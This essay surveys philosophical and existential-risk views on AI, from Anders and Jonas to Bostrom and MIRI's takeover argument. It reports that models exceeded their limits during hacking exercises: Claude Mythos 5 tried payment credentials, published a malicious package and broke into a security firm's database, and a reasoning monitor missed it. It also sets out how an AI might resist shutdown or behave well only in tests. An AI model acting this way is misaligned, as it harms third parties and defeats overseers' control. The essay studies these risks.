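# What technological advance threatens about human beings: survival, status and meaning

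## What can it mean to say that technology threatens human beings?

People have argued since at least the late eighteenth century that technology endangers human beings as such, and not only the workers or users of a particular machine. Romantic writers of that period turned against factories and a mechanical picture of the world. Philosophers including Martin Heidegger and Herbert Marcuse took up the question again in the twentieth century. Since about 2000, a separate literature has developed on technologies that could cause human extinction.

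Artificial intelligence (AI) has drawn these discussions together. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) remarked that AI "somehow gets closer to our skin than other technologies". He suggested that this may be because its builders aim at something central to how people see themselves, as feeling, thinking, intelligent beings. He also named a more basic fear, that AI may end the era of human control on Earth. A person can have either worry without the other.

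Two technical terms come up throughout the debate. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values it is meant to pursue, but this definition doesn't say who decides what those are. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) quotes Ngo and colleagues, who speak of goals that match "human values or interests". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, calls a system misaligned when its goals conflict with the intentions of "developers, users, or society more broadly". Developers, users and society can want different things, so an AI may serve its owner and still work against the public.

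As of late 2026, AI systems work for long stretches without supervision and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. They are not superintelligent in the sense just given, and the methods for aligning them remain imperfect.

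### Survival, status, meaning and self-rule

A survival threat is a danger that human beings, or whatever is valuable about their future, will cease to exist. These two losses are distinct. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, without mentioning *Homo sapiens*. In most later usage, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts biological extinction as existential on the assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects. Anyone who thinks that descendants or other successors could carry on those prospects has to explain what would make those successors a continuation of humanity.

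Status covers two things that people easily confuse: moral standing, which is being owed respect, and rank, which is how capable someone is compared with others. A chess champion who loses to a program drops in rank but keeps all her rights. An enslaved scholar in the ancient world might have outranked his master in learning, yet the master denied him the respect he was owed regardless of his learning. A machine that outperforms everybody would, by definition, end humans' rank as the most capable, but it would take a further argument to show that it also damages their moral standing.

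A life has meaning when something besides pleasure makes it worth living, such as purpose, achievement or being needed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes the loss of meaning under "ikigai risks", after the Japanese word for a reason to live. In these scenarios people are safe and well supplied, but AI outperforms them at art, research and every other task that used to give them purpose. People might respond by setting up artificial constraints that keep human effort relevant, but it is an open question whether a purpose preserved this way would satisfy anyone.

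Self-rule is the power of people, individually and collectively, to decide how they live. It can shrink even when technology works as designed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists loss of control over AI under risks from malfunctions, but lists risks to human autonomy under systemic risks, along with effects on the labour market.

Not everyone separates these. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, uses "existential risks" to cover both near-extinction and scenarios where people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. This broad usage helps in stating how bad an outcome would be, but it is less useful for deciding what to do, since two people can agree that existential risk deserves priority when one wants to prevent deaths and the other wants to protect parliaments.

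### What a full account of a threat has to explain

A full account of a threat explains what valuable thing is at risk, what mechanism endangers it, who or what is responsible, and what would remove the danger.

The philosopher Nir Eisikovits, writing in Fortune (2023), described a threat to people's capacity to judge for themselves whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch. As people pass such judgments to algorithms, they get less practice and are likely to become worse at making them. Human survival is not at stake. Responsibility is harder to assign, because each employer or bank that automates a decision may have a good reason to do so, and the damage comes from their combined effect. The natural remedy is to keep people practising, which would mean leaving some decisions with them even where the algorithm does better, and some people would be subject to worse decisions as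 a result.

The more familiar fear is that a misaligned superintelligence will kill everyone. The threatened value is human life and its future, and the mechanism is a very capable system pursuing a goal that conflicts with human survival. Responsibility falls on those who build and release the system, and the remedy is to align it or not build it. This remedy does not address disuse. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* argues that even AI that seeks no power and does what people intend would use up their options and their capacity for future action. The argument assumes that human agency does not preserve itself, because it evolved in biological and social surroundings that AI will change. A critic could reply that institutions can deliberately protect agency. But if the assumption is right, self-rule would still be at risk even if alignment succeeded completely.

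The mechanism is usually the least carefully argued part of a claim that technology threatens human beings. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every step from an initial failure to a permanent outcome needs its own evidence. Global disruption need not lead to the collapse of civilisation, and collapse need not lead to extinction, because populations are scattered and differ in how much they depend on infrastructure. Less dramatic threats, such as a permanent loss of self-rule, need the same step-by-step support. People delegate decisions all the time and take them back when they are unhappy with the results, so anyone who predicts a permanent loss must explain why people could no longer do this.

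### The main families of thought

Existential-risk theorists study events that could end humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. They tend to measure a danger by how much of the future it would destroy.

Transhumanists hold that people may and should use technology to exceed present human limits, including ageing and death. Many of them hope for posthumans, beings whose capacities greatly exceed those of any present human. Successionists think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Bioconservatives reject some enhancements because they believe these damage human nature or dignity.

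The Romantics of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries defended imagination, feeling and living nature against mechanism in both work and thought. Heidegger located the danger not in any machine but in enframing (*Gestell*), his term for a way of seeing in which everything appears as stock to be ordered and used.

Critical theorists, who draw on Karl Marx, look instead at the society that directs the technology. They criticise instrumental reason, in which people reason about efficient means but treat the choice of ends as outside reason. They also write about alienation, the separation of people from their work, its products, one another or their own powers.

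These families disagree especially sharply about who or what is responsible for the threat. A bioconservative can blame the doctor who offers an enhancement, and a critical theorist can blame an owner or an economic order, but Heidegger holds that nobody chose enframing.

### A comfortable world

Suppose an AI runs the economy and the government well. Nobody dies because of it, and everyone is comfortable. People still choose their meals, friends and hobbies, but the AI makes all the important decisions, including what the laws are, what gets built and who receives which treatment. This arrangement may have arisen gradually, without anyone planning it, or through a handover, the deliberate transfer of society's main decisions from people to AI. In autumn 2026, leaders in AI quarrelled publicly over the prospect of a handover.

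Human beings survive in this world but have lost their rank. Their moral standing is unclear, since the AI might treat them well out of respect for them or as a good owner treats a dog. Whether their lives have meaning depends on how much being needed matters. The story is explicit that they no longer govern themselves collectively.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe something close to this case. They represent the state of a civilisation by three descriptors: biological survival, civilisational capacity, and meaningful human agency, the last on a rough scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence). The comfortable world does well on survival and capacity and sits near 0 on agency. Low agency alone does not make it an existential catastrophe in their sense. The loss must also be permanent, with no realistic way to restore human influence, and extensive enough to curtail humanity's future potential,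 and judging that, they concede, involves judgments of value about which kinds of influence matter. Their bookkeeping of probabilities makes room for the case:

P(existential outcome) = P(existential outcome with a catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without one)

Here a catastrophe means a disaster on the scale of civilisation. Anyone who estimates existential risk by adding up disasters treats the existential risk that involves no disaster as zero, perhaps without noticing. That risk includes the comfortable world. But none of the three descriptors covers meaning or status, so a world could score well on all three and still alarm a Romantic.

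The families would judge the comfortable world roughly as follows.

- An existential-risk theorist would ask whether people could ever take the decisions back, and would call it a catastrophe if they could not and if this closed off most of what humanity might have become.
- A transhumanist would welcome the health and plenty, and would object if the AI held people to their present limits.
- A successionist would not much mind the loss of control, and would want to know whether the AI's own existence is worth anything.
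- A bioconservative would think that people with intact bodies and no responsibilities live beneath human dignity.
- A Romantic would expect imagination and feeling to wither in people for whom a machine arranges everything.
- A follower of Heidegger would find the danger in the smoothness itself, because people have become one more stock to manage and can hardly see themselves in any other way.
- A critical theorist would ask who owns the AI and who chose its ends, and would suspect that the comfort conceals domination.

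Several of these verdicts could change if we learned whether the arrangement in the comfortable world is reversible, whether people there may enhance themselves, whether the AI has experiences, or who owns it. It is hard to think of a fact about how well the AI governs that would change the verdict of the bioconservative, the Romantic or the Heideggerian.

### Do people disagree about forecasts or about values?

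In *Why They Disagree* (December 2025, later revised and extended), Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong tried to measure something like this difference. They studied the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many of them with AI researchers and entrepreneurs. The revised version covers episodes from 2018 to March 2026.

Two language models independently broke each guest's opinions into chains of reasoning from premises to a conclusion, and a third model compared the results and produced a final version. Each premise is a present or past fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a value judgment or a definition. The researchers then paired optimists with pessimists on the same topic. A pair counted as disagreeing only if no single person could hold both conclusions, which was true of 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs on existential risk. Within those pairs, the models looked for the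 root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences.

The table shows each kind of premise's share of root disagreements next to the share it would have if people disagreed about each kind in proportion to how often they used it.

| Kind of premise | Existential risk: expected | Existential risk: found | Jobs: expected | Jobs: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
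| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

On both topics the speakers disagreed mostly about how the world works and what will happen. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually enough for engineers to add safeguards as they go, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent control is impossible and a failure would allow no second chance.

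The extraction looks sound, since two doctoral students checked 200 of the chains and accepted 196 without reservation. Speakers often leave their values unstated, but the models were instructed to recover unstated premises, and 42.5% of the value judgments in the data are of that kind. The choice of speakers and topic is a bigger limitation. People who nearly all think extinction would be terrible will debate how likely it is. A successionist would disagree with both LeCun and Yampolskiy about values, and it is hard to tell from podcasts how common such views are.

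The pattern was different for the third topic, AI and human relationships. Value judgments made up 33.4% of disagreements there, compared with an expected 25.6%, but the difference is not statistically significant, with only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions to compare. In one pair, Eugenia Kuyda argues that conversational AI can reduce loneliness, while Andrew Huberman prefers real human company. Huberman does not dispute the measured benefits, but he doubts whether feeling better thanks to an artificial partner counts as the good that people want from one another, and no forecast about AI would settle that question.

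## What would be lost if technology ended the human species?

Hardly anyone favours human extinction, but people oppose it for different reasons. Some object to the deaths, some to the loss of everyone who would have lived later, and some think there ought to be human beings whether or not they are happy. These reasons can support different policies, so values still matter. Nuclear weapons made choosing between these reasons a practical matter.

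### The bomb and the limits of imagination

The German philosopher Günther Anders, in *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956), divided history into three chapters. In the first, all men are mortal. The second began when the extermination camps showed that all men are exterminable, and the third when the hydrogen bomb made mankind as a whole exterminable. Anders thought this last step changed even ordinary death, because people had always died in a human world that would outlast them and might remember them. If mankind perished and left no memory in any being, he wrote, every love and struggle would have been in vain, as if nothing had ever existed.

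Human extinction would not erase the past, since a kindness happened even if nobody is left to remember it. It is easier to defend the claim that extinction would take away some of the worth of what people do beforehand. Planting a forest or writing a constitution gets much of its point from the people who come later. If there will be no such people, the work is worth less even while everyone involved is still alive.

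Anders also tried to explain why people who knew about the bomb carried on as usual, which he called apocalypse-blindness. Teknovatøren's *Apocalyptic Blindness and the Atomic Bomb* (2018) gives his formula for it: utopians cannot produce what they imagine, whereas we cannot imagine what we have produced. He thought that people have a limited capacity for feeling. They have scruples about murdering one man, fewer about shooting a hundred, and none about bombing a city, because a city full of dead people remains only a word to them. In his view, organisation makes this worse, because so many people each perform a small step that nobody counts as the agent and everyone keeps a good conscience. In 1956 he complained that people were passing responsibility to calculating machines, which calculate the best means to an end without including the continued existence of the world among the factors.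 In a 1957 text reproduced on the website Aphelis, he added that the people who control the bomb are just as incompetent in this respect as everyone else.

His remedy was to exercise the moral imagination until it catches up with human power, though he admitted that its capacity might be fixed. The psychology is plausible, but it can't show that a particular danger is real. Someone who stays calm about a forecast of doom may be blind to the danger, or may have examined the forecast and found it unconvincing.

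### A duty that there be human beings

In *Technology and Responsibility*, Hans Jonas (1973) argues that moral philosophy had so little to say against ending the human race because all earlier ethics took the presence of people in the world for granted and dealt with how contemporaries should treat one another. Kant's categorical imperative, for example, requires that you could will the principle of your action as a universal law without contradicting yourself. But there is no contradiction in the thought that humanity will one day cease to exist, or that people now alive will secure their own happiness by preventing later generations from existing, so Kant's test does not rule out sacrificing the future for the present.

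Jonas proposed a new imperative, which he worded in several ways. One version requires that the effects of an action be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". A simpler version is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". He addressed the imperative mainly to public policy, because private choices rarely have effects on this scale. He also held that humanity ought to go on even if unhappiness persistently outweighed happiness, or immorality outweighed morality.

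In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas added a rule for acting under uncertainty, which Dinneen (2014) quotes in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*: "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". Jonas argued for this rule because the stakes are enormous and our ability to predict what technology will do lags behind our ability to build it. He concluded that nobody may gamble with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole". Unlike Anders, Jonas thought ordinary fear could more or less deal with nuclear war. He worried about slow catastrophes, in which growing production, consumption and population pass some natural limit. People don't spontaneously fear what will happen to strangers in two hundred years, so he thought they had a duty to cultivate that fear.

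The first of two difficulties with this is its foundation. Jonas argued that living nature has purposes, that having purposes is better than having none, and that human beings, who alone can take responsibility, must therefore continue to exist. In *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, Bertrand Guillaume (2019) objects that this reasoning is normative from the start and risks being circular. Jonas partly conceded this in an endnote that Dinneen highlights, where he wrote that his starting axiom "exploits a spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible options. Many people share that preference, but the argument gives those who don't no reason to adopt it.

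The other difficulty with Jonas's rule is practical. As Guillaume explains, a worst case counts for Jonas even if it is improbable, as long as it is possible. But refusing a technology can also end in disaster, if the technology would have stopped a plague or an asteroid. When either choice could end in disaster, someone has to judge which disaster is more likely, and the rule was meant to make that unnecessary. Bostrom considers one such comparison in a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence.

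### Counting the lives that would not happen

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, and he believed most people think the opposite. With today's population, the second war would kill some 80 million more people than the first. It would also prevent all later human history, and the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years. The comparison assumes that the surviving 1% would rebuild.

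In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom calculated the size of this loss. He also slightly revised his 2002 definition of existential risk, which now covered the "premature extinction" of Earth-originating intelligent life or the destruction of its potential for "desirable future development". "Premature" means before technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as is feasible. The word "desirable" brings a value judgment into the definition.

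Like the earlier version, this one does not protect *Homo sapiens* as such, and Bostrom now explained why: he sees no reason to suppose that a biological species concept tracks what we have reason to value. If people changed themselves until they no longer belonged to the species, that might be very good, and permanently closing off any such change might itself be an existential catastrophe. Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, counts as one too. (Whether an AI could be a worthy successor is a further question, which he leaves open here.)

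The sum uses only biological humans on Earth. Suppose a billion people can live here sustainably for a billion years, and each lives a hundred years:

10^9 people × 10^9 years ÷ 100 years per life = 10^16 lives

Now suppose somebody reduces existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, which is one in a hundred million, or 10^-8:

10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

On these assumptions, a reduction in risk far too small for anyone to notice is worth as much as saving a hundred million lives. Bostrom recommends a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

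He states most of the assumptions himself: lives usually have positive value, their values add up, and it doesn't matter when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. Anyone who thinks we do no wrong by failing to create happy people will reject the last assumption, which removes most of the 10^16 from the calculation.

Jonas would reject Bostrom's method of adding up the value of future lives. He doesn't base our duty to preserve humanity on a sum, so the duty doesn't weaken if future lives turn out badly, whereas Bostrom's total would turn negative if the average life were worse than nothing. The two also disagree about what has to survive. If humanity settled for ever into contented farming villages, Jonas could accept this as far as humanity's continuation is concerned. For Bostrom it would be permanent stagnation, which in his framework is comparable in seriousness to extinction.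 If people instead redesigned themselves into something unrecognisable, Bostrom might be delighted, but Jonas doubted that we have the right or the qualifications to try.

A common complaint against this calculation is that it lets tiny probabilities, multiplied by vast values, override everything else. Bostrom, for example, considers a future in which minds run on computers, with room for 10^52 lives of ordinary length, and gives this figure a 1% chance of being right. Even then, he writes, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. His figures multiply to 10^30. An error by a factor of ten billion makes no difference to his conclusion, which is a good reason to be uneasy about this kind of reasoning.

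The smaller sum also assumes more than it seems to. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such estimates have been inflated, and a simple calculation shows how this could happen. To live through a billion years, humanity must survive ten million centuries. Bostrom reports that typical estimates of existential risk for this century are 10 to 20 per cent. If every century carried a risk of 10%, humanity could expect only about nine more centuries after this one, or nine billion more lives at a billion per century. Cutting this century's risk by 10^-8 would then save about 90 lives in expectation instead of a hundred million. The larger figure requires the risk to fall to less than one in ten million per century and stay there. That may happen if humanity spreads out or grows wiser, but anyone who relies on the larger figure has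 to argue that it will.

Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb rather than an absolute principle, which weakens the complaint somewhat. For AI, there is a better reply that works without counting future generations. If there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone now alive, the expected death toll is about 800 million people. The argument then depends on whether the probability is anywhere near that high.

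### The argument that AI would kill everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. Its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, a book whose title is its conclusion. MIRI's essay *The Problem*, published the same year, sets out its argument in five steps.

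1. AI will not stop at the human level, so if development continues, superintelligence will follow.
2. A superintelligence will pursue goals persistently, because solving long problems requires it.
3. Present methods cannot give it the goals its makers intend.
4. With the wrong goals, it would have reason to do things that kill everyone, as a means or as a side effect.
5. It would be able to do them.

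MIRI concludes that human extinction is the default outcome unless governments halt the development of advanced AI worldwide. It wants them to first build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down advanced AI projects.

The best supported of these claims is that AI will pass the human level. In Go, programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest, and transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. AI has since outdone mathematicians on problems they had worked on for decades. But a computer can practise Go and proofs very quickly and check the results at once, while diplomacy, war and biology give slower and less clear feedback. There seems to be no ceiling at the human level, but it is less certain that AI will surpass people in everything at about the same time.

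To explain persistence, MIRI uses the chess program Stockfish. Whatever the opponent does, Stockfish finds another way to try to win, though it presumably has no feelings about winning. MIRI argues that an AI that can complete large projects in a world full of surprises must behave similarly, and will then treat people who want to switch it off or change its goals as obstacles. Even if much of this is right, the AI may not need a goal that extends beyond its current job. Most customers would want to buy a system that works persistently for a month and then stops. MIRI could answer that the system would still have a reason to resist being switched off during that month. Much of the danger therefore depends on whether training can produce a system that is both persistent and willing to stop.

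MIRI thinks engineers can't reliably give an AI the goals they intend. They choose a learning algorithm and the data, then grow a network they don't understand. MIRI's main analogy is evolution, which selected human beings for reproductive success but left them with a taste for sugar and fat that served them well until they invented junk food. The analogy is imperfect because engineers, unlike evolution, can inspect what they produce, notice a problem and retrain it. MIRI replies that retraining shapes only the behaviour testers can see. An AI that meant to seize power would behave well until it had a real chance, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that an AI is safe.

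This part of the case is the hardest to answer, but it only removes a reason for reassurance and doesn't show that the goals are bad. To show that, MIRI relies on the claim that most possible goals would be disastrous for us. But training doesn't pick goals at random from all the possible ones. It uses human writing and human ratings, so it might produce a system whose goals are somewhat wrong but still include some regard for people.

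People often object that a superintelligence with the wrong goals need not want to get rid of us. MIRI agrees, just as a builder need not hate the crabgrass on a construction site, but the superintelligence could still cause our extinction. It could use the matter and energy we depend on, it might remove us because we could build a rival superintelligence, or its factories could make the planet too hot to live on. Trade would not protect us either. Economists have shown that a stronger party can gain from trading with a weaker one, but people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars.

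All of this assumes an AI that gives human lives little or no weight. The Earth is a very small part of what a spacefaring AI could use, so even a slight concern for people might lead it to spare them. It could also stop us from building a rival by taking away our computers, without killing us. People would then survive but no longer govern themselves, perhaps in something like the comfortable world described earlier. Bostrom could still call that an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, but the objection makes extinction less certain.

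As for ability, MIRI asks us to imagine a nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than we do, completing about two hundred years of thought every week. It concedes that their technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time. Killing eight billion scattered people is also harder than defeating their armies. One suggestion is that industrial heat could kill people wherever they live, but this depends on self-replicating machinery that does not yet exist.

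### What the incidents of 2026 add

Until recently, toy experiments were almost the only way to test these claims. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. All four happened during exercises in which a model must hack a target machine to retrieve a piece of secret text. The models were told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

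The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public store from which most Python software comes. It needed an email address to do this, a phone number to get the email address, and money to get the phone number, so it tried credentials for payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real.

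MIRI predicts this pattern of tenacity and of acquiring resources as a means to other goals. The incident also supports its doubts about testing. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the monitor, on reading that reasoning, also concluded that nothing was real. Anthropic now says that when it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) in July, it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

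Other findings fit MIRI's picture less well. Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 episode from various points with altered evidence. The model carried on when the hints that the situation was real became clearer, but it stopped when the evidence was unambiguous, which Stockfish would never do. Another model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real, though in most reruns it kept going. Training also seems to make a difference. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after correctly saying that the setting was simulated.

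Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide anything and no cooperation between copies in any of the four cases. The models were following instructions to hack something, without the safeguards that customers' versions carry. The incidents are therefore evidence about persistence and the weakness of present tests, but almost none about whether a superintelligence would have reason to kill people, or could. The problem extends beyond one company and one faulty connection. Axios's *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after British government testers had deliberately given it internet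 access.

### How likely is it, and how could anyone tell?

MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively. The essay also collects estimates from others. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has spoken of a 10% chance within twenty years, and in April 2024 he said he thought the risk was more than 50%. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, said in August 2023 that the probability of an extinction-level catastrophe was somewhere between 10% and 90%. These estimates address different questions, with different time limits and conditions, and all predate the incidents of 2026. They show little more than that well-informed people do not regard the danger as negligible.

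For five steps to yield MIRI's figure of 90%, each must have a probability of about 98%, given the ones before it. Someone who gives each step 80%, which is already pessimistic, ends up at 33%. MIRI can reply that several of the steps can come true in more than one way, and that only one takeover attempt has to succeed. Even a one-in-three chance of extinction would justify most of the caution MIRI asks for. The difference between 33% and 90% matters more for whether to accept the heavy burdens of a worldwide ban.

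Critics say that none of this is testable. Others add that talk of extinction serves the companies building AI, though this criticism fits MIRI poorly, since MIRI wants those companies stopped. MIRI itself says that a theory about how a superintelligence behaves when it could take over can be tested only once. Jonas described a similar difficulty with any warning in *The Imperative of Responsibility*. People prophesy doom in order to prevent it, so a prophet who succeeds appears to have been wrong. That is true, but a prophet who really was wrong can offer the same defense.

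Bostrom replies that being unable to measure a danger doesn't make it small. If you can't tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, the cave is unsafe for you. He also points out that a reassuring calculation may contain a mistake. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis is flawed. If the risk would be one in a thousand in that case, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. The same reasoning lowers high estimates, since an argument for near-certain doom may also be flawed.

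MIRI's conclusion is also more testable than its critics claim. Researchers can check whether systems that work for longer become harder to stop, whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour outside them, and whether new training removes a fault or only hides it. Good results on all three would make MIRI's conclusion much less likely but could not rule it out. MIRI would say that no result counts until an AI has a real chance of winning against humans. Anyone who accepts that can no longer rely on evidence from weaker systems and must decide, as Jonas did, whether the mere possibility of the worst outcome is reason enough to refuse the technology.

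## Why do transhumanists see more danger in leaving human beings as they are?

Transhumanists don't think ordinary life is safe, though debates about extinction usually treat it as the safe option. About 170,000 people die every day, and almost everyone now alive will die within a century. Transhumanists regard this as a catastrophe that people tolerate because it has always happened, and they look to technology to prevent these deaths.

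### The present condition as the problem

The British biologist Julian Huxley popularised the name "transhumanism". In his essay *Transhumanism* (1957) he agreed with Thomas Hobbes that human life had mostly been "nasty, brutish and short", afflicted by poverty, disease, overwork and cruelty. He thought the whole species could now transcend itself if it wished, and described the result as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He expected this to come from a better understanding of human nature and better social conditions.

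Bostrom argued in *Transhumanist Values* (2005) that short lives, limited memories and narrow senses restrict present-day human beings to a tiny part of the ways of living that are physically possible. A chimpanzee cannot understand what people get out of philosophy, and people may be just as unable to understand what a posthuman could enjoy. For Bostrom, the core transhumanist value is the opportunity to explore these possibilities.

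Bostrom uses the philosopher David Lewis's theory of value to explain why people should care about goods they can't imagine. Lewis held that something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you knew it fully and were thinking clearly. On this theory you can have values you haven't discovered yet, like someone who would love music but has never heard any. But knowing posthuman life fully might require becoming posthuman, and a posthuman's approval may be weak evidence of what is good for you now.

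Bostrom sets three conditions for the transhumanist project: global security, technological progress and wide access. Security matters because an existential catastrophe would end it permanently. He therefore has a reason for caution, which he has to weigh against the deaths that occur during any delay.

### The dragon and the missile

*The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005) is Bostrom's best-known statement of the case against ageing. A dragon demands ten thousand people every evening, and later many more. After every weapon fails, the kingdom builds a railway to deliver the victims efficiently, and wise men say that the dragon belongs to the natural order. Engineers eventually work out that a missile could pierce its scales, but the king is slow to fund them. When the missile finally kills the dragon, he realises that starting years earlier could have saved millions of people.

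In the fable, the dragon stands for ageing, and the wise men stand for everyone who accepts it. Their consolations do little harm while nobody can stop the dragon, but they lead to avoidable deaths once somebody can. This is a strong argument for research into ageing if ageing, like the dragon, brings no benefits, which some bioconservatives deny in the name of human dignity. The fable is a poorer guide to superintelligence, which might wipe out humanity, whereas the king's missile might miss the dragon but cannot destroy the kingdom.

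### The reversal test

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that many objections to enhancement come from an attachment to whatever already exists. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), they cite an experiment in which experimenters gave students either a mug or a bar of chocolate, then let them swap it for the other. About 90% kept what they had, though it is unlikely that nearly all of them had been given the one they preferred.

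Their test applies to anyone who thinks it would be bad to raise people's intelligence. If that person thinks lowering it would be bad too, they must believe that the present level is about the best possible, and they owe us an explanation of why. Likewise, someone who opposes both raising and lowering the world's life expectancy, now roughly 73 years, has to explain why that length is best.

There can be good reasons to keep a human trait at its current level. Evolution may have struck a balance that meddling would upset, or the change itself may be disruptive. Bostrom and Ord add a second test for people who object to the disruption. Imagine that a chemical is about to get into the water and make everyone less intelligent, and that doctors prevent this with a permanent enhancement. Years later the chemical disappears, so people will become cleverer than they ever were unless someone poisons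 the water again. Hardly anyone would do that, so it is difficult to argue that the higher level of intelligence is bad in itself.

The test can expose a prejudice, but it doesn't show that a particular enhancement is worth having. Bostrom and Ord accept risk as a legitimate reason to refuse an enhancement, and the risk with superintelligence is that everyone dies.

### The arithmetic of launching

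Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, discussed whether people should speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, analyzes the question in much more detail. He compares developing superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a heart patient who will die of the disease without it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play goes home healthy.

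Call the years that people can expect without superintelligence L₀, the years they can expect after a successful launch L₁, and the probability that the launch kills everyone at once x. Launching then gives an expected (1 − x) × L₁ years, so it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × L₁ > L₀, or x < 1 − L₀/L₁

For L₀ Bostrom uses 40 years, roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. For L₁ he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which works out at 1,400 years. The threshold is

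1 − 40/1,400 = 0.97

On these assumptions, a launch with a 96% chance of killing everyone would still raise life expectancy. Assuming a lifespan of 400 years would lower the break-even risk only to 90%, but the break-even risk would fall to 33% if superintelligence added just 20 years. The result depends on superintelligence stopping ageing and on nearly everyone getting the treatment.

### When to launch

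The simple rule compares launching today with never launching. In reality people could wait while researchers make the technology safer, so Bostrom next assumes that safety work removes a fixed fraction of the risk each year. Waiting also has a cost, because in his model one person in forty dies each year in the meantime. His formula for the best date amounts to launching when the risk has fallen to

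(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r the rate at which the risk shrinks. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the answer is 19%. At that point another year of work would cut the risk by about two percentage points. But during that year, about two in every hundred people who would have survived the launch would die of other causes, so there is nothing more to gain.

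With a starting risk of 50%, people would wait 9.4 years to reach this point. If safety work halved the risk every year, they would wait 3.9 years and launch at a risk of about 3%. If it removed only 1% of the risk a year, they would launch immediately at 50%, because waiting would reduce the risk too little. Slow progress on safety can therefore be a reason to accept more danger.

Bostrom then adds three complications. People may care less about years in the distant future, so he discounts them by 3% a year, which makes a long future life worth less and favours waiting. Life after a successful launch may also be better, and if it is twice as good, people have more reason to hurry. Finally, an extra decade may matter less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately, and this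 caution also favours waiting. The table adds these assumptions one after another.

| Assumptions | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year | Risk 80%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 9.4 years | launch now | 14.3 years |
| Plus 3% discounting | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Plus life twice as good | 6.7 years | launch now | 27.1 years |
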